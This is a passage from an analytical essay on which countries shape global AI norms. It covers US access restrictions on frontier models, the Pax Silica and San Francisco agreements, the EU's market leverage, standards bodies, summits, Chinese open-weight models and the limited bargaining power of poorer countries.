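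Customers can change some of this behaviour, although most people use the model without changing it. A business that builds on a model can give it standing instructions, within limits the developer sets, and anyone with the skills can retrain an open-weight model.

### Control over who may use a model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Lawfare describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

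Anthropic understood that the US government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union had been offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a few trusted organisations, all American. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

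OpenAI's next models went through a similar process. At the government's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and received approval for a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing, although the government calls its framework voluntary. The framework is secret, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

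The United States therefore has great power over when a frontier model is judged safe enough for the rest of the world, but using that power may weaken it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that the June order gave other countries a reason not to build their future on American AI. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warns that sales could go to Chinese rivals. A bank in Jakarta that relies on an American model now has good reason to keep a second supplier, and each customer that does so reduces the effect of the next order.

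### Chips, minerals and Pax Silica

Open-weight models are harder to withdraw. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one, because a country that wants to run a large model for millions of people needs advanced chips or an account with a cloud company that has them. The United States restricts chip exports, and China has used its hold over rare earths, metals that electronics makers need.

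In December 2025 the United States and six other countries launched Pax Silica, a group that coordinates supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for a separate statement on AI. That statement, published by Japan's foreign ministry as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and proposes that members explore exporting their AI technology together. A country that signs it to get better access to computing also endorses its position on AI regulation.

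The commitment to Pax Silica is weak. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few concrete results so far. But its membership suggests that the United States gains influence from other countries' dependence on it. The World Bank finds that the signatories tend to depend on the United States for defence and trade, while the United States depends much less on them as customers. It acknowledges that some may have joined for the investment.

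The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, is a precedent. Countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States were slower to support it or never did. The World Bank attributes this to governments taking their dependence into account even when nobody threatens them.

In November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. All but India are high-income countries. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, objected in *San Francisco Declaration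 Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) that the ten were forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

### Laws that companies must obey to sell

The European Union has no company on the scale of OpenAI, but it has hundreds of millions of fairly rich consumers. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells AI there, wherever the company is based. A company will normally obey such a law if

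profit from the market > cost of obeying

Suppose a European Union law requires a safeguard that costs $20 million a year to provide. A company that earns $2 billion a year in the EU will pay for it. If the same company earns $3 million a year in Kenya, it will leave the country or ignore an identical Kenyan law.

The company then has to decide whether to offer the safeguard elsewhere. If a separate European version costs $5 million a year to maintain, and extending the safeguard worldwide costs $2 million, the company will extend it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Kenyans would get the European safeguard, whether or not it suited Kenya, and their government would have had no influence over it.

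Europe has recently used this power less. It delayed its rules for high-risk AI after a shift towards innovation and competitiveness that the World Bank attributes to industry lobbying. The European Commission announced in June that the European Union had joined the American-led group too (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

A poorer country can sometimes apply the same kind of pressure, as the Philippines did when it blocked the chatbot Grok until its developer added safeguards. British and European regulators were also pressing the developer, so the ban may not have been decisive.

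### Standards committees and testing institutes

Much of the detail in AI rules comes from technical committees. The main international one for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, run jointly by two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. National standards bodies send experts who draft and comment on each document, and every participating country has one vote. These standards are voluntary until a government or a large customer requires them. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

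Each country on the committee has one vote, but some countries have more influence than others over its standards. By the time countries vote, a small group of experts and companies has typically spent years on the draft. A national standards body with two AI specialists can't follow dozens of drafts at once. The American standards institute also runs the committee's secretariat, which organises the work but doesn't decide the votes.

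A country can influence how others apply standards it did not write. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, proposed a system that continuously tracks where advanced American chips are and who uses them. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that G42 built it on American cybersecurity standards and offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. If they adopt it, a Gulf company will have designed much of the system for enforcing a rule that the US government wanted.

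Government testing institutes influence norms by choosing which dangers to measure and how. Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of these institutes in 2024, and Kenya was the only founder that was not high-income. The models that Kenya's testers examined in Swahili were open-weight. To test closed models, an institute needs the cooperation of the developer and now perhaps of the US government.

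Britain's institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the United States relied on its own evidence when it withdrew the model. Chatham House warns that such restrictions shut out foreign institutes and weaken the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis.

The American executive order of June 2026 also requires national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Foreign governments may have to accept release decisions based on a standard they can't read, let alone dispute. At the G7 summit of rich democracies that month, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to SecurityWeek.

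### Summits and the United Nations

Poorer countries are most visible at summits, where it is easy to take part. The agreements signed there have little force, but the lists of signatories show which governments can gather support.

| Document | Signatories | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Brazil, China, India, Kenya and many others | United States, United Kingdom |
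| Pax Silica Declaration, from December 2025 | 25 by August 2026, including India and the Philippines | China, Canada, Mexico |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | United States and nine partners | China, the European Union |

The 2025 Paris statement had broad support, and the Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories includes countries as small as Djibouti. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that US Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris summit that governments should put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. Sixteen months later, 35 countries endorsed a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in the Pax Silica statement on AI. Lawfare finds that the G7's statements similarly moved from concern about safety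 to messages about prosperity. American pressure may explain part of this shift, but many governments had their own reasons to want growth.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. Bean notes that the summit's declaration describes a large unmet demand for AI skills and education in poorer countries. India put that demand on the agenda, but meeting it depends on others. Bean suggests expanding a training scheme that Pax Silica runs with Stanford University.

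Signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November promise to allow outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though their government did not. Two of the largest developers and both leading AI powers did not sign.

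Developing countries have most of the votes at the United Nations. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and on 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Chatham House thinks even minimal global governance is impossible without the United States and its AI companies, and the Trump administration prefers agreements with individual partners. A majority can therefore pass a resolution on AI, but it can't make the US government release a model or submit one for inspection.

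China presents itself as the alternative. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and promised to help poorer countries build up their AI. The offer appeals to governments outside Pax Silica, and China could help set the organization's agenda from the start. How much a country such as Senegal benefits will depend on whether members get computing power and a real vote, or mainly the right to attend meetings.

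### Whether Chinese open-weight models bring China influence

People in poorer countries can use Chinese open-weight models without a foreign bank card or the US government's permission. Nobody can count these users exactly, because anyone can copy a model and run it without telling its developer. Microsoft estimated at the start of 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The estimate probably reflects DeepSeek's free chat service more than copies that Africans run themselves. Chatham House observes that most countries depend on some American AI technology, while others prefer Chinese open models. A single firm may well use both, for example by running a Chinese model on an American cloud.

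The use of Chinese models abroad could give China influence through how those models behave. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's models avoid subjects such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Some of that behaviour remains when people run the models outside China. Skilled users can remove it, as the American company Perplexity did with one DeepSeek model within weeks, but a school that installs the model probably won't.

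A country gains less influence from foreign users' dependence on its AI models when the models are open than when they are closed. If a Kenyan ministry had been using Fable in June, it would have lost access overnight. A ministry running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers could keep using them whatever Beijing decided. China could still refuse to publish the next model, which would hurt the ministry more as the old one became outdated.

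The World Bank describes a slower way to gain influence. When a country's engineers and infrastructure depend on a technology, they add to its scale and strengthen the power that supplies it. The United States and China both encourage this dependence, the United States through a programme that exports complete packages of AI hardware and software, and China through the networks and data centres of its Digital Silk Road. If most African programmers learned on Chinese models, Chinese formats and tests could become the default in Africa without any treaty.

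Nobody has yet shown that adopting Chinese models changes a government's position on AI rules. Russia, Belarus and Cuba are heavy users of DeepSeek, but they were friendly with China already, and American companies don't serve them. Comparing each government's position before and after a popular Chinese release would help separate the effect of using the models from the politics that led people to them.

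### What middle powers can bargain with

A country has leverage when the other side would lose more from a breakdown than the country would, and would struggle to find a replacement. Having many users, workers or mines gives a country little leverage if companies can easily find them elsewhere.

India passes this test better than any other poorer country. OpenAI has cut its prices to keep Indian users, and few other markets could replace them. According to the Asia Society, India also brought chip designers and mineral-processing capacity to Pax Silica when it joined in February 2026. Yet India is still giving up tax revenue to attract foreign cloud and data-centre companies, which it has promised a tax holiday until 2047.

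India has also influenced norms by building digital systems that other countries want to copy. Its public payments system handles about 70% of the country's digital payments, and any private company can build on it. Several countries have shown interest in a related Indian system that lets people control and move their own data. A government that adopts such a system also adopts some of India's views about who should control data, without any pressure from India.

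The Gulf states have money and energy, which AI companies need for data centres. Bean lists Mubadala, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, among the proposed backers of a Pax Silica fund. In return for chips, the UAE accepts close American scrutiny of how it uses them. It may win better terms and help design the controls, but it has not gained the right to decide who gets the chips.

Brazil has some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths, but the World Bank doubts that such reserves alone bring much bargaining power, because most developing countries lack the plants to process the minerals. China's hold over rare earths depends heavily on processing, so Brazil would have to build that industry before its minerals could give it similar influence. Coalitions are quicker to build than a processing industry. When Brazil hosted the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, the group's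 leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, though they lacked the power to impose it.

Kenya supplies skilled people and data work. A 2023 investigation found that some Kenyans who labelled data for AI companies earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, often for reviewing disturbing material. The work was essential, but a few large buyers could hire from a huge pool of workers in many countries, so neither the workers nor their government had much say over the terms. Kenya's Swahili testers are harder to replace, and their results matter to any developer that wants to show its model is safe in East Africa.

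Most countries get less leverage from their data than its volume suggests. The World Bank notes that the data is scattered across agencies, informal businesses and dozens or hundreds of languages, many too small to justify a special model. A developer that can't get one country's records will usually do without them.

Hosting a data centre can give a government more bargaining power over time. Before a company builds, it can make governments compete for the investment. Afterwards it can't move the building, so the government can raise taxes or impose new rules on data. Companies know this, so they make shorter commitments or demand higher returns where they distrust a government. A country gains lasting influence this way only if it uses its new power sparingly.

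### The position of low-income countries

Low-income countries have almost none of these advantages. About 0.2% of their people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI would lose very little if these countries banned it. None of them is on the World Bank's list of Pax Silica signatories, where India and the Philippines are the only countries below the high-income group.

Countries with small markets can still gain influence by acting together. If ten countries that are each worth $3 million a year to a company adopt the same law, the company would lose $30 million a year by leaving them all, enough to justify a $20 million safeguard. The countries would have to agree on one text and enforce it together, since the company could otherwise withdraw from the strictest and stay in the rest. Shared testing would also save money. For example, one laboratory could check a Hausa model for both Niger and Nigeria.

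Small countries would still depend on others if they tried to build all their AI at home. The World Bank warns that national AI systems would still rely on foreign hardware, split the market and lose economies of scale. It recommends that countries use several suppliers and open-weight models, work in coalitions, and take part in standards work. These steps would make it easier for a country to refuse bad terms, but would give it little power to set terms for others.

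### Whether mismatch itself costs a country influence

Countries poorly served by AI often also have little influence over its norms, but it is unclear why. A poor fit could lead people to spend less on AI, which would reduce their government's leverage over companies. Poverty could cause both, since companies have little reason to design for a small market or to obey its laws. Weak influence could also cause the poor fit, because a country with no say over tests and training priorities may get AI that suits it less.

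The June order is evidence that a country does not gain control over AI models just because they suit its people. Fable and Mythos suited Canada and Australia about as well as they suited the United States, since all three countries have the same main language and similar wages, but Canada and Australia still lost access.

India has more influence over AI norms than many small rich countries that AI suits far better, even though AI handles many Indian languages badly and Indians use Claude much less than the country's population would suggest. The size of India's market and workforce seems to matter more than how well AI suits it. China is a more extreme case, since American companies don't design for it at all and it has built its own models and chips.

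Comparing Kenya with neighbouring Tanzania helps to hold constant how well AI suits a country. Swahili is widely spoken in both, and a given model handles it equally well in both. The quality of AI's Swahili therefore can't explain why Kenya helped to found the network of testing institutes and Tanzania did not. Kenya is richer, it has a larger technology industry, and its government has been more active in AI diplomacy, any of which could explain the difference.

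Mismatch could still affect a country's influence through the market. The next example uses the same $20-million-a-year safeguard and the generous assumption that AI designed for local conditions would double a company's profit in poorer countries. All the figures are invented.

| Market | Profit now | Profit with well-matched AI | Does the company accept the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $2,000 million | $2,000 million | Yes, in both cases |
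| Large poorer country | $100 million | $200 million | Yes, in both cases |
| Medium-sized poorer country | $15 million | $30 million | Only with well-matched AI |
| Small poorer country | $3 million | $6 million | No, in both cases |

Better design changes the result only for the medium-sized country, and it may not change even that. Misra and colleagues' estimate implies that removing the language barrier would raise AI use by about a fifth. If profit rose by the same proportion, the medium-sized country would be worth $18 million to the company, which would still refuse. The small country would gain far more from joining with nine similar countries than from a better-designed chatbot.

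Mismatch could matter more if AI systems make more decisions about people. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) imagine advanced AI that allocates credit, contracts and insurance according to digital records. A street trader without such records would get no loan, do less business and leave even fewer records for the next decision. They argue that such people could eventually lose their economic relevance and, with it, their political leverage. They have not tested this hypothesis. It also concerns individuals more than governments, since they expect rich and well-connected people in the same countries to stay included.

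A country can even gain bargaining power from AI that fits it poorly. The network of testing institutes needs Kenya's help more because models handle Swahili less well than English. This advantage is small and lasts only while developers care about the test results.

On this evidence, the premise correctly identifies which countries have influence but is mostly wrong about why they have it. The United States and China have influence because they control models and chips, and Europe because it controls access to a rich market. Countries that resemble the United States gain little influence from it, and mismatch probably explains only a small part of poorer countries' weakness.

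The records of standards committees could provide a better test. Committees normally record each national delegation's comments on a draft and whether they accepted them, so researchers could compare how often one country succeeds on different subjects. Suppose a committee accepts 30% of Kenya's comments on AI for office documents, which suits Kenya fairly well, but only 10% of its comments on speech recognition, which suits it badly. If richer countries did equally well on both subjects, Kenya's size and income couldn't explain the gap. If Kenya instead did better on speech recognition, its experience of bad speech recognition would probably be a source of influence.
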